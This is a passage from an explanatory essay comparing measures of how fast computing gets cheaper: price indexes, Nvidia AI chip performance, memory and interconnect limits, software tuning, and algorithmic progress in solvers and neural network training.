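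These chips are not typical, because SPEC results come mainly from servers, which firms buy for work such as finance and telecommunications. Coyle and Hampton suggest that the rising cost of fast arithmetic on fractions may reflect demand from AI and other heavy computing, and that chip shortages during the pandemic may have made it worse. Their series also covers only the price of the chip, not memory, disks or the rest of the computer.

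How much graphics processors improve the overall figure depends on their share of the world's computing, which nobody knows, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If the share started at 1 percent in 2006 and grew 10 percent a year, the cost of computing halved about every 16 years between 2015 and 2022. If it grew 30 percent a year, reaching half of all computing, the cost halved every 44 months. With shares based on the list of the 500 fastest supercomputers, the cost halved every 61 months. Kurzweil's method counts only the machine that is the best buy, so it gives graphics processors full weight as soon as they become the best buy.

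### How economists adjust prices for quality

A price index is meant to separate changes in price from changes in the product. If a computer costs the same as last year but is twice as fast, its buyer is better off, but an index that follows only the price doesn't reflect this. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to estimate how much the economy produced, so national statistics depend on an accurate index. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the United States has used Grimm's price indexes for chips in its national accounts since 1996.

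A small example shows the two main methods. Three computers differ only in speed, and model C goes on sale in the second year:

| Model | Speed | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 GHz | $1,000 | $800 |
| B | 2 GHz | $1,600 | $1,280 |
| C | 4 GHz | not on sale | $1,600 |

The matched-model method compares only models on sale in both years. A and B each became 20 percent cheaper, so the index falls 20 percent. The method never compares unlike machines, but it leaves out the new model, C.

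The hedonic method estimates what buyers pay for each characteristic. In year 1, doubling the speed raised the price by 60 percent, from $1,000 to $1,600. At that rate, a 4 GHz machine would have cost about $2,560 in year 1, so C's price of $1,600 is 37.5 percent below that estimate. The geometric average of the three price falls is 26 percent.

Kurzweil's method compares the lowest price per GHz available each year. That was $800 in year 1, for B, and $400 in year 2, for C, so the cost of computing fell 50 percent. The same five prices give a halving time of 37 months by the matched-model method, 27 months by the hedonic method and 12 months by Kurzweil's.

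The hedonic figure is lower than Kurzweil's mainly because buyers in the example paid only 60 percent more for twice the speed. Kurzweil counts a computer that is twice as fast as twice the product, while the hedonic method counts it as 1.6 times the product. Economists consider this a strength of the hedonic method because the index then reflects what the improvement was worth to buyers.

The matched-model method can also give the right answer if sellers cut the prices of old models to compete with new ones. In the example, the prices of A and B would have to fall by 37.5 percent to match C. But if a chip maker keeps each old model's list price fixed until it discontinues the model, a matched-model index shows no price decline, even if every new model is a much better buy.

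### What the price indexes show

The table sets the estimates that Tuomi cites for desktop computers beside figures from Nordhaus's study.

| Estimate | Period | Yearly fall | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berndt and colleagues, desktop computers | 1976–1989 | 18% | 42 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, desktop computers | 1989–1994 | 34% | 20 months |
| Berndt and colleagues, desktop computers | 1994–1999 | 41% | 16 months |
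| Pakes, personal computers | 1995–2000 | 17% | 45 months |
| US government index, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% | 25 to 29 months |
| US producer price index, personal computers and workstations | 1993–2004 | 31.2% | 22 to 27 months |
| Nordhaus, cost of computing | 1990–2002 | 57.5% (logarithmic) | 14 to 15 months |

The ranges for the government indexes allow for uncertainty about units. Nordhaus says all his growth rates are logarithmic, but some of the figures he took from other studies seem to be ordinary percentages. For example, his table has prices falling 38.3 percent a year from 1989 to 1999 in the Berndt estimates. Falls of 34 and 41 percent a year in the two halves of that decade average just under 38 percent in ordinary terms, and adjusting for inflation brings that close to his number. As a logarithmic rate, the inflation-adjusted fall would be nearly 50 percent.

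If that is right, the two ways of measuring differ less than they seem to. Berndt's estimates imply a halving every 17 months in the 1990s, and Nordhaus's series implies one every 14 to 15 months. Pakes's figure is the outlier. Hedonic estimates can differ this much because researchers choose which characteristics to include and whether to let the price of each change from year to year.

### The case for each method

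Kurzweil's objection that a single measure misses most of the innovation also applies to hedonic indexes, which capture only improvements in the characteristics their equations include. For example, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used an equation for desktop computers that included clock speed, memory, disk size, a few brand names, and features such as a fax modem and speakers. It had no benchmark of how fast the computer ran programs, so it missed the improvement when a processor did more work per clock cycle at the same clock speed.

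Nordhaus argues that a hedonic index, which prices the parts that go into a computer, is accurate only if each part's price reflects what the part adds for the user. He also objects that the method uses a fixed list of features, while the features that matter keep changing. He prefers to measure the cost of doing a given task.

Economists reply that people don't buy computers only to compute, so a computer that is twice as fast but has the same screen, keyboard and disk is not twice as good. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and the case, which improve more slowly than processors. Paul Chwelos's 1999 survey of users and specialists found that they cared about performance and memory, but also about compatibility, network connections, standard parts and the operating system.

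Nordhaus accepts this and thinks it is the main reason his price falls are larger than the official ones. His own example suggests the effect is modest. In it, computing makes up all of a computer's price in 1965 and a quarter of it in 2005. Leaving out the other parts would raise the yearly fall only from 45 to 48 percent, which shortens the halving time by about a month. The official indexes for the 1990s fell about 20 to 25 points a year less than his, so most of the gap must come from something else, probably differences in how speed is valued.

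Even Nordhaus's series may also understate how fast computing improved, because a benchmark only includes tasks that the computers of its day can handle. Simulating the particles inside an atomic nucleus was part of the SPEC tests of 2000, but no machine of the 1940s could have done it in a reasonable time at any price. The cost of computing would have fallen faster than in his series if measured by today's tasks, though the cost of simple addition would have fallen at about the same rate as his series, at least until the late 1970s.

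### Newer indexes and the official figures

Official statistics may understate recent progress. Coyle and Hampton report economist David Byrne's estimate that about 80 percent of American electronic equipment production is adjusted using price indexes with little or no research to show that they separate quality changes from inflation. A later study by Byrne and colleagues (2023) measured chip output by the number of transistors on chips of different types. The resulting prices showed a smaller boom in the 1990s and a smaller slowdown after the late 2000s than the official figures did.

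Coyle and Hampton found an even larger gap. Between 2000 and 2005, the official chip index they used fell about 6 percent a year, halving in more than eleven years, while their four SPEC measures of processor cost fell by an average of 36 percent a year, halving every 19 months. After 2015 the two series fell at about the same slow rate. But the official index is a poor comparison because it covers "other semiconductor devices", a category that includes wafers and heat sinks and probably leaves out most processors. Nordhaus reports that the producer price index for all semiconductors fell about 50 percent a year between 1990 and 2004.

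They also updated an index of what British customers pay to rent computers from Amazon's cloud service, adjusted for hardware performance. Prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competition entered the British market, and more slowly after the mid-2010s. Hardware could not have improved so much in a few months, so competition lowered the price of the same computing power. This fits Tuomi's argument that price trends also reflect market conditions.

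## AI chips: Nvidia's thousandfold gain in ten years

An AI chip came closest to a 12-month doubling in the comparison with Kurzweil's 2003 notebook. Companies design AI chips mainly to run neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions or billions of numbers called weights. Nvidia is the largest seller of these chips, and its chief scientist, Bill Dally, has published a breakdown of gains by level that comes to almost exactly one doubling a year.

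### Dally's count

Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, a talk at the Hot Chips engineering conference, started from Nvidia's K20X of 2012, which could perform 3.94 trillion operations per second. The H100 of 2022 reaches 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. Both are theoretical peak speeds. He divided the gain among four factors:

| Factor | Gain | Doublings | Doubling time over ten years |
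|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | about 16-fold | 4.0 | 30 months |
| Complex instructions | about 12.5-fold | 3.6 | 33 months |
| Manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm | about 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 91 months |
| Skipping zeros | about 2-fold | 1.0 | 120 months |
| All four together | 1,000-fold | 10.0 | 12 months |

This is the pattern Kurzweil described, since no single factor doubled in less than 30 months. But manufacturing supplies only 13 percent of the doublings here, compared with nearly all of them in Kurzweil's figures. Dally said at the conference that "by and large, the biggest gain we got was from better number representation" (StatNano, 2023, reprinted from IEEE Spectrum).

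A year later, Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, extended the count to the B200, which peaks at 20,000 trillion operations per second. That is a 5,000-fold gain in 12 years, or one doubling every 11.7 months. He raised the factor for number formats to 32 and the factor for manufacturing to 3, and added a factor of 2 for size because the B200 joins two very large pieces of silicon in one package. He left the factors for complex instructions and skipping zeros unchanged.

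### Why each factor makes a chip faster

A number in a 32-bit format has about seven significant digits. An 8-bit whole number can take only 256 values, but it needs much less circuitry. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so an 8-bit multiplication takes 64 small steps and a 32-bit one takes 1,024, or 16 times as many. Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process roughly agree. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers uses 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) of energy and 282 square micrometres of silicon, while multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers uses 3.1 picojoules and 3,495 square micrometres. Heat limits how fast a modern chip can run, so using less energy per operation lets it do more operations per second.

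Short numbers also take less energy to move. Fetching 32 bits from main memory takes 640 picojoules, about 170 times as much as multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Complex instructions instead reduce the energy spent fetching and decoding each instruction and collecting the numbers it needs. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction, while the arithmetic in a simple 16-bit multiply-add (multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third) takes 1.5. A conventional processor uses 250 picojoules per instruction, even when it only adds two 16-bit whole numbers, and the addition itself takes about 0.03.

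Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and this work is regular enough for one instruction to cover a lot of arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, describe the matrix units, called Tensor Cores, that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Each unit multiplies two 4-by-4 grids and adds a third in one clock tick. Each of the 16 results needs four multiply-adds, so doing them one at a time would take 64 instructions and 192 fetched numbers, whereas the matrix unit needs one instruction and 48 numbers.

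Dally gives 110 picojoules for the arithmetic in one matrix instruction. Adding the overhead and dividing by the instruction's 64 multiply-adds gives 2.2 picojoules each, compared with 31.5 for the simple instruction. This 14-fold saving is close to the 12.5-fold gain in his count.

The last factor comes from skipping multiplications by zero. Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can often set them to exactly zero with little effect on the answers. Since 2020, Nvidia's matrix units have been able to skip these weights, but only if at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. This does not speed up networks that developers have not prepared in this way, or programs that use all their numbers. Without this factor the gain is 500-fold, a doubling every 13.4 months.

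### How much manufacturing contributed

Manufacturing's small share of the gain depends partly on how Dally assigns credit. *Programmable Accelerators*, a set of slides by Nvidia researcher Pellauer (2024), lists chips with 7.1 billion transistors in 2014, 21.1 billion in 2017 and 54.2 billion in 2020. The count doubled every 25 months, and designers needed these transistors to build the matrix units.

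The formula for conventional processors, which multiplies transistors, clock speed and work per tick per transistor, gives a different split. In Nvidia's specifications, the two chips at either end of Dally's count compare as follows:

| | K20X (2012) | H100 (2022) | Change | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 7.1 billion | 80 billion | 11-fold | 3.5 |
| Clock speed | 0.73 GHz | 1.83 GHz | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
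| Multiply-adds per tick per million transistors | 0.38 | 6.8 | 18-fold | 4.2 |
| Skipping zeros | no | yes | 2-fold | 1.0 |

On this count, more and faster transistors account for 4.8 of the ten doublings. Dally's factor of 2.5 for manufacturing equals the rise in clock speed, so he may have counted all the gains from extra transistors as design gains. Half a doubling of the 4.8 comes from chip size rather than better manufacturing, since the H100 is about 45 percent larger than the K20X.

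The third row shows a rise in work per transistor cycle, which fell in conventional processors. AI chips avoid that loss because neural networks can keep thousands of arithmetic units busy at once. But the K20X's operations were 32-bit and the H100's are 8-bit. Counting each 8-bit operation as a quarter of a 32-bit one reduces the 18-fold gain to about 4.5-fold.

In *The Accelerator Wall*, Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019) turned this kind of separation into a general method for accelerators, which are chips designed for one kind of task. The method divides an accelerator's total gain by the part due to more, faster or more efficient transistors, according to the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects. The result, called the chip specialisation return, measures how well the designers used the transistors they had. To estimate the transistors' part, Fuchs and Wentzlaff examined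 more than 1,000 chip data sheets, according to a press article in BINUS University's *The Accelerator Wall*.

A rough version of the method, using only transistor counts and clock speeds, gives Nvidia a specialisation return of about 36-fold in ten years. That is 5.2 doublings, slightly more than half of those in the total gain. Counting shorter number formats in proportion to their bits lowers the return to 9-fold, and also excluding the gain from skipping zeros lowers it to 4.5-fold.

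### Whether the gains can be repeated

Fuchs and Wentzlaff argue that specialisation cannot replace better manufacturing for long. Most of the benefit of specialisation comes from arranging a given number of transistors to suit a task. Once that arrangement is nearly optimal, further gains require more transistors, so the returns from specialisation shrink if the number of transistors stops growing.

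Dally's figures for complex instructions support the argument. Overhead used to take 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic, but with the latest matrix instructions it takes only 16 percent as much. Removing all of it would cut the energy per operation by at most about 14 percent. Shorter number formats are also near their limit. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. Complex instructions and shorter formats together supplied 7.6 of the ten doublings in Dally's 2023 count.

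The step from the H100 to the B200 already looks like the slowdown that Fuchs and Wentzlaff predicted. In the same 8-bit format, the B200's peak speed is 2.5 times the H100's, but it has two pieces of silicon instead of one. Each piece is therefore 1.25 times as fast after two years, and at that pace speed would take more than six years to double. Manufacturing barely changed between the two chips, so the comparison is a fair test of what design can add on its own, though it is only one test. A later Princeton study, *Area bloating and the future of specialization* (2026), models the next eight manufacturing nodes, because the transistor shrinking that made specialisation possible is now slowing too.

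Dally is more optimistic. In 2024 he expected better number formats, better skipping of zeros and less data movement to make hardware about ten times more efficient, or 3.3 more doublings, but he gave no date. His evidence includes an experimental chip that performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with the 9 trillion he lists for the H100. The experimental chip did this with 4-bit numbers and at its lowest voltage, where chips run slowly, and it measures only 0.15 square millimetres. A full-sized product would have to run faster and spend more energy moving data, so it would probably keep only part of the gain.

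### When an 8-bit operation is worth a 32-bit one

Whether the gain from shorter number formats is real depends on the program. An 8-bit whole number has to round 1.5 to 1 or 2, an error of up to a third by Dally's measure. Neural networks tolerate this well because each result adds up many products and the rounding errors partly cancel. If a network gives equally good answers with 8-bit numbers, its user gets the same output from much less hardware, so it is fair to count the whole gain, but only once.

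Programs that simulate weather or molecules often need 64-bit numbers, and AI chips have improved much more slowly at 64-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 2.05 years for chips with many 64-bit units and every 3.79 years for chips with few. Nvidia's fastest chips have become slower at 64-bit arithmetic since 2022 because the company has used the space for matrix units instead.

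They also criticise Huang's law, the claim that the AI performance of Nvidia's chips more than doubles every year. It is named after the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A version that Nvidia presented in 2024 shows a 1,000-fold gain in eight years, a doubling every 0.8 years. It compares 16-bit operations on the P100 of 2016 with 4-bit operations on the B200, and it assumes that the B200 can skip half the operations because they involve zeros. Multiplying each speed by its number of bits and not counting the skipped operations reduces the gain to about 130-fold, a doubling every 14 months. Part of that gain comes from the move to matrix units and the second piece of silicon, and it is not adjusted for the B200's higher price.

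### Speed per dollar and per watt

Dally's 1,000-fold and 5,000-fold gains are per chip, regardless of price or power use. In his 2024 talk he put the gain in energy efficiency at 1,250-fold over 12 years, which is a doubling every 14 months. This implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power as the K20X. The 14-month rate still counts the gains from shorter number formats and skipped zeros in full.

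Independent studies hold the number format fixed, or adjust for its length, and find longer doubling times:

| Study | Sample | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia data-centre chips, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 62% | 17 months |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same | 32-bit speed | 51% | 20 months |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | those with known prices | 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 24 months |
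| Del Sozzo and colleagues | those with known prices | 32-bit speed per dollar | 31% | 31 months |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | fastest chip of each year | 16-bit speed per watt | 55% | 19 months |
| Rahman, Epoch AI | AI chips from several makers | 16-bit speed | 36% | 27 months |
| Rahman, Epoch AI | leading AI chips | 16-bit speed per watt | 40% | 25 months |
| Epoch AI | 24 chips, weighted by sales, 2023–2025 | bit-operations per dollar | 49% | 21 months |

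The two estimates of the doubling time for 16-bit speed differ by ten months, mainly because of how they treat matrix units. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, counts the gain from matrix units as additional to the 36 percent. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit a single trend through general-purpose and matrix units, because the two compete for space on the same chip, so their rate includes the jump between them. Their rate describes past progress better, since the jump was a real gain for anyone running neural networks, but Rahman's is safer for forecasting because Nvidia can introduce matrix units only once.

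The studies also sampled different chips. Rahman used Epoch AI's dataset of more than 170 AI chips, including many that few companies use. Del Sozzo and colleagues included only chips from Nvidia, which dominates the market. They also used 32-bit speeds for chips from before 2016, which had no 16-bit units, so even their 16-bit trend includes some gain from switching to a shorter format.

Estimates of energy efficiency are closer together. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) finds a doubling about every two years, and Del Sozzo and colleagues find one every 19 months. Both doubling times are well above the 14 months in Dally's count.

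Prices are the weakest part of the evidence. Nvidia rarely publishes them for its data-centre chips, and large customers negotiate, so Del Sozzo and colleagues left about a third of the chips they studied out of the per-dollar trends. They also did not adjust prices for inflation. Correcting for inflation of about 2.5 percent a year would shorten their per-dollar doubling times by one to three months.

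Epoch AI avoids one of these problems by looking at what buyers spent. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total computing power of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them, adjusted for inflation. It measures computing power in bit-operations, the peak number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers, so switching to a format half as long and twice as fast brings no gain. Computing power per dollar doubled every 21 months, with a 90 percent interval of 17 to 28 months.

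But progress was far from steady. Performance per dollar grew only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of chips that includes the B200. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 percent more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, a doubling in 13 months. That is close to Kurzweil's rate, but measuring only 2023 would have shown almost no progress. Over a longer span, Epoch AI compares the P100 of 2016 with Nvidia's GB300 of 2025. The newer chip is about 200 times as fast and costs 5.5 times as much, so performance per dollar rose 37-fold, a doubling every 21 months.

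The seller's profit margin also affects these figures. The TPU v6e, which Google designed for its own data centres, delivers almost six times as many bit-operations per dollar as an H100. But Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit. If buyers moved from Nvidia to cheaper suppliers, measured price-performance would jump even if the chips did not improve.

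### Peak speed and the speed of real programs

All these studies use peak speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates them at a clock speed that a chip can sustain only for a short time. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read from main memory per second, is a bigger obstacle. In Nvidia's data-centre chips it doubled only every 41 months, against 17 months for 16-bit speed. Bandwidth per dollar grew less than 8 percent a year, doubling about every nine years.

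A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, shows the effect. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip must read all the model's weights. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 described by Dally reads 3.4 terabytes per second, so it can write at most 49 tokens per second for a single user. Each token takes about 140 billion arithmetic operations, so at its peak speed, without skipping zeros, the chip could do the arithmetic for 14,000 tokens per second. Reading the weights therefore limits it to about 0.3 percent of its peak arithmetic speed.

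Operators recover much of the loss by answering many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. Each user's conversation takes up memory, which limits how many users a chip can serve together. Shorter formats also help, since a model with 4-bit weights has half as much data to read as one with 8-bit weights. In this respect they are more useful than matrix units, which speed up only the arithmetic.

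Large models also have to run on many chips at once. Dally estimates that it takes 20 chips to hold one copy of the weights of GPT-4, a language model from 2023, so the links between chips can limit the speed of the whole system. *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, by the venture capital firm Wing, gives an example using measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis. A B200 running the DeepSeek R1 language model produced 941 tokens per second in a server with eight chips. The same kind of chip produced 4,130 in a rack that connects 72 of them with fast links. The chip's peak speed is the same in both systems, so the entire 4.4-fold difference comes from outside the chip.

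Results on complete programs can also improve quickly because engineers rewrite the software. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark that measures how long a system takes to train a neural network, the H100 was up to 6.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, had been when first tested two and a half years earlier. This would be a doubling every 11 months. But better software alone had made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast by then. If both figures come from the same test, the new chip contributed only a factor of 2.7, which is a doubling every 21 months. The H100's peak speed was 3.2 times the A100's.

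AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, depend even more on the system around the chip. SemiAnalysis found that agents reuse so much of their earlier text that memory capacity and the transfer of stored data between machines become critical. Because the ratio of arithmetic to memory varies so widely between uses, *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues for systems that combine several kinds of hardware.

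Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents recently grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the combined peak speed of AI chips, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. Both increases came mostly from buying more chips, so neither measures price-performance. But their ratio suggests that each unit of peak speed completed almost 80 percent more agent work than a year earlier, probably because of faster links, more memory and better software.

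## Software and algorithms: fewer operations for the same result

How much of a chip's peak speed a real program reaches depends partly on the programmer. Programmers can also look for ways to get the same result with fewer operations. For a fixed task, both kinds of gain multiply with those from hardware, because

results per dollar = peak operations per dollar × share of the peak used × results per operation

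Hardware makers raise the first factor. Programmers raise the second, which cannot exceed 100 percent, by fitting a program to the machine. The third rises when someone finds a better algorithm, a step-by-step method for solving a problem. Algorithmic efficiency is the reduction in operations that better algorithms bring.

### One calculation, seven programs

In *There's plenty of room at the Top* (Science, 2020), MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson and colleagues showed how much the second factor can vary. They multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 grids of numbers on one server with 18 cores. The task takes about 137 billion additions and multiplications, which the server could in theory finish in 0.16 seconds.

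| Version of the program | Running time | Gain over the previous version | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 25,552 s (7 hours) | | 0.0006% |
| Java | 2,373 s | 10.8-fold | 0.007% |
| C | 543 s | 4.4-fold | 0.03% |
| C, using all the cores | 70 s | 7.8-fold | 0.24% |
| Work cut into blocks that fit the caches | 3.8 s | 18.4-fold | 4.3% |
| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 1.1 s | 3.5-fold | 15% |
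| Programmer picks those instructions by hand | 0.41 s | 2.7-fold | 40% |

Python works out what each instruction means while the program runs, whereas a C compiler translates the whole program in advance. The largest single gain came from using the caches well. In a lecture on the same example, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), which has slightly different timings, swapping the order of two loops made the C program 6.5 times as fast, and the change takes seconds to make. C stores each matrix row by row, so a program that reads along the rows usually finds the next number in the cache, while one that reads down the columns keeps going back to main memory.

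The last version is about 63,000 times as fast as the first. That is 16 doublings, or 16 years at Kurzweil's rate, but a program can gain this only once. All seven versions carry out the same 137 billion operations, so none of the gain is algorithmic. The last version runs at 40 percent of the peak speed, so with the same operations it could become at most 2.5 times as fast. Part of the 63,000-fold gain only recovers speed that a program loses when chip makers add cores it does not use.

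The example is also extreme. A developer who repeated the comparison in PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018) had expected an even larger gap between Python and C. He warned that Python is completely unsuited to this problem, so the results exaggerate the gap. Programs that mostly wait for a user or a network would gain far less.

### Wirth's law

Most programmers choose to give up some speed for properties that, according to Leiserson, they often value more, such as compatibility, reliability and ease of maintenance. In the 1970s they had little performance to spare. The Apple II of 1977 had 48 kilobytes of memory, and many programs would not fit on the machines of the time without intense tuning, according to later slides for the same course (MIT, 2024).

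Wirth's law is that software slows down faster than hardware speeds up. It is named after Niklaus Wirth, who credited the remark to a colleague, Martin Reiser, in *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995). Taken literally, the law means that users' tasks take longer every year, but Wirth's examples concern program size more than speed. A text editor from about 1970 needed 8,000 bytes of storage, and he estimated that its successors needed about 100 times as much.

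Kurzweil replies that users gain new features in exchange. In a 2001 essay, he compared speech recognition programs. One sold in 1985 cost $5,000, had a 1,000-word vocabulary and required a pause after each word, while one sold in 2000 cost $50, had a 100,000-word vocabulary and could recognize continuous speech.

This is a good answer to the charge that heavier software is pure waste, but it doesn't give a doubling time. New features have no common unit, and the 2000 program also ran on a much faster computer, so multiplying its gains by the hardware gains would count some improvements twice. A user who only wants to open the same kind of document as before still gets the slower program. How much this slowdown reduces the growth in computing speed depends on the program, and neither Wirth nor Kurzweil measured it across ordinary software.

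### Why the gain depends on the size of the problem

The third factor, results per operation, often depends on the size of the problem, even for one algorithm. The fast Fourier transform from Kurzweil's list needs roughly N × log2(N) operations for a signal of N samples, while the direct method needs roughly N². The fast method therefore reduces the number of operations by a factor of about N / log2(N), which is about 100 for 1,000 samples and 50,000 for a million.

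Faster hardware increases this advantage because people use it to work on larger problems. On a computer 1,000 times as fast, the direct method can handle a signal only about 32 times as long in the same time, since 32² is about 1,000. The fast transform, starting from 1,000 samples, can handle one about 500 times as long.

Matrix multiplication gains less. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two grids of numbers by cutting each into quarters and multiplying seven pairs of blocks instead of eight. Repeating the method on the blocks saves another eighth of the multiplications each time. Grids of 64 by 64 allow six rounds, which give at most a 2.2-fold saving in multiplications. The maximum saving is 5-fold for grids of 4,096 by 4,096 and about 14-fold for a million by a million. The method needs extra additions and moves more data, so real programs stop after a few rounds and save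 less.

For a fixed problem, hardware and algorithmic gains multiply exactly. If the problem grows, part of the algorithmic gain comes from the hardware that made the larger problem feasible.

### Programs that plan and schedule

The longest records of algorithmic progress come from solvers, programs that find the best plan under a set of limits. An airline might use one to assign crews to flights at the lowest cost. In linear programming, every limit and cost is a weighted sum. Mixed-integer programming also requires some answers to be whole numbers, since an airline can't assign half a crew to a flight. This requirement makes problems much harder to solve.

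Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind two leading solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, ran old and new releases on the same hardware. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (2012), he reported that linear programming software became about 3,300 times as fast from 1988 to 2004, while computers became 1,600 times as fast. Together, these gains cut a two-month calculation to about one second. For mixed-integer problems, he found that software improvements alone made solving nearly half a million times as fast between 1991 and 2012.

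Koch and colleagues (2022) did a similar comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020, in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, and found much smaller gains:

| Study | Software gain | Doubling time | Hardware gain | Doubling time | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bixby, linear, 1988–2004 | 3,300-fold | 16 months | 1,600-fold | 18 months | 9 months |
| Bixby, mixed-integer, 1991–2012 | nearly 500,000-fold | 13 months | held fixed | | |
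| Koch, linear, 2001–2020 | 9-fold | 76 months | 20-fold | 56 months | 32 months |
| Koch, mixed-integer, 2001–2020 | 50-fold | 43 months | 20-fold | 56 months | 24 months |

The difference is partly due to the periods covered. Bixby's period includes the late 1990s, when a single release of CPLEX was about ten times as fast as the one before because its developers had finally implemented decades of published theory. Koch's method also leaves out much of the progress, because comparing running times requires problems that both solvers can finish, and the old solver can't finish many problems that a modern one solves in seconds. Koch and colleagues say that their factors considerably underestimate algorithmic progress for this reason.

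Bixby, Gurobi's chief executive, had a commercial interest in reporting large speedups. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that he designed the test and did the analysis. But they think the test's time limit makes the result conservative, because when an old solver hits the limit, the test records the limit instead of the longer time the solver needed. They add that the trend looks smooth partly because it averages many problems of varying difficulty.

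Another test comes from SAT solvers, which look for true-or-false values that satisfy a long logical formula. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Fichte, Hecher and Szeider in which solvers from 2019 running on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as solvers from the early 2000s running on computers from 2019. In this experiment, about twenty years of improvements in software helped about as much as twenty years of improvements in hardware.

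### How uneven algorithmic progress is

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers a wider range of software: SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research (including solvers) and machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware. This matters for Kurzweil's total because, if hardware alone doubles performance every 18 months, algorithmic gains half as large bring the combined doubling time to 12 months, and equally large ones bring it to 9.

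But fields with good records probably attract a lot of effort, so these six may not be typical. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, tried to avoid this problem by collecting 113 families of algorithms from textbooks and research papers. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to transform what people could do with them. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 percent of the families had improved at least as much as hardware.

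They measure how the number of operations grows with problem size in theory, which can be a poor guide to practice. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) gives an example from linear programming. The ellipsoid method's running time is guaranteed not to grow exponentially with problem size, yet no version of it has performed satisfactorily on real problems. Solvers instead use the dual simplex method, which has no such guarantee but works extremely well. A count based on theory would miss much of the progress that Bixby measured.

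The combination formula therefore cannot use one software rate for all problems. If the algorithms for a family of problems stopped improving decades ago, users with those problems get only the hardware gain.

### Training neural networks

Algorithms for training neural networks have improved faster than most. Hernandez and Brown counted the arithmetic operations needed to train a network to the accuracy of AlexNet, which set a record for recognising images in 2012. By 2019, this took 44 times fewer operations than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months. With hardware that doubles in price-performance every 24 months, the cost of reaching AlexNet's accuracy would halve in under ten months.

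Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated how much less computation models needed each year to predict text equally well. They found a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.8-fold a year, which is a doubling about every 8 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports Whitfill's argument that larger training runs also tended to use newer methods, and that correcting for this could reduce the estimate about tenfold.

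Estimates of software progress from late 2025 range from about 3-fold a year (a doubling every 8 months) to about 60-fold a year (a doubling every 2 months). The low figure, from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), describes the cost of using models. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reached the high figure by comparing the training computation of models that matched earlier ones on benchmarks.

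Scher measured how much computation a later developer needs to match an earlier score, which takes less than reaching that score first. The first model to reach a score is often larger than it needed to be. Later developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one (distillation) and use better training text and fine-tuning. All of this lowers the computation needed to match an old score, but much of it does not help a developer set a new one. Ho and colleagues held fixed how well a model predicts text, which also reflects fewer of these improvements than a benchmark of science questions does.

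*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools four estimates, giving half the weight to the 3-fold figure from prices and a sixth to each of the others. It argues that the efficiency of using models is the ideal measure for its purpose. The pooled estimate has a 90 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year, which means a doubling time of 4 to 19 months.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

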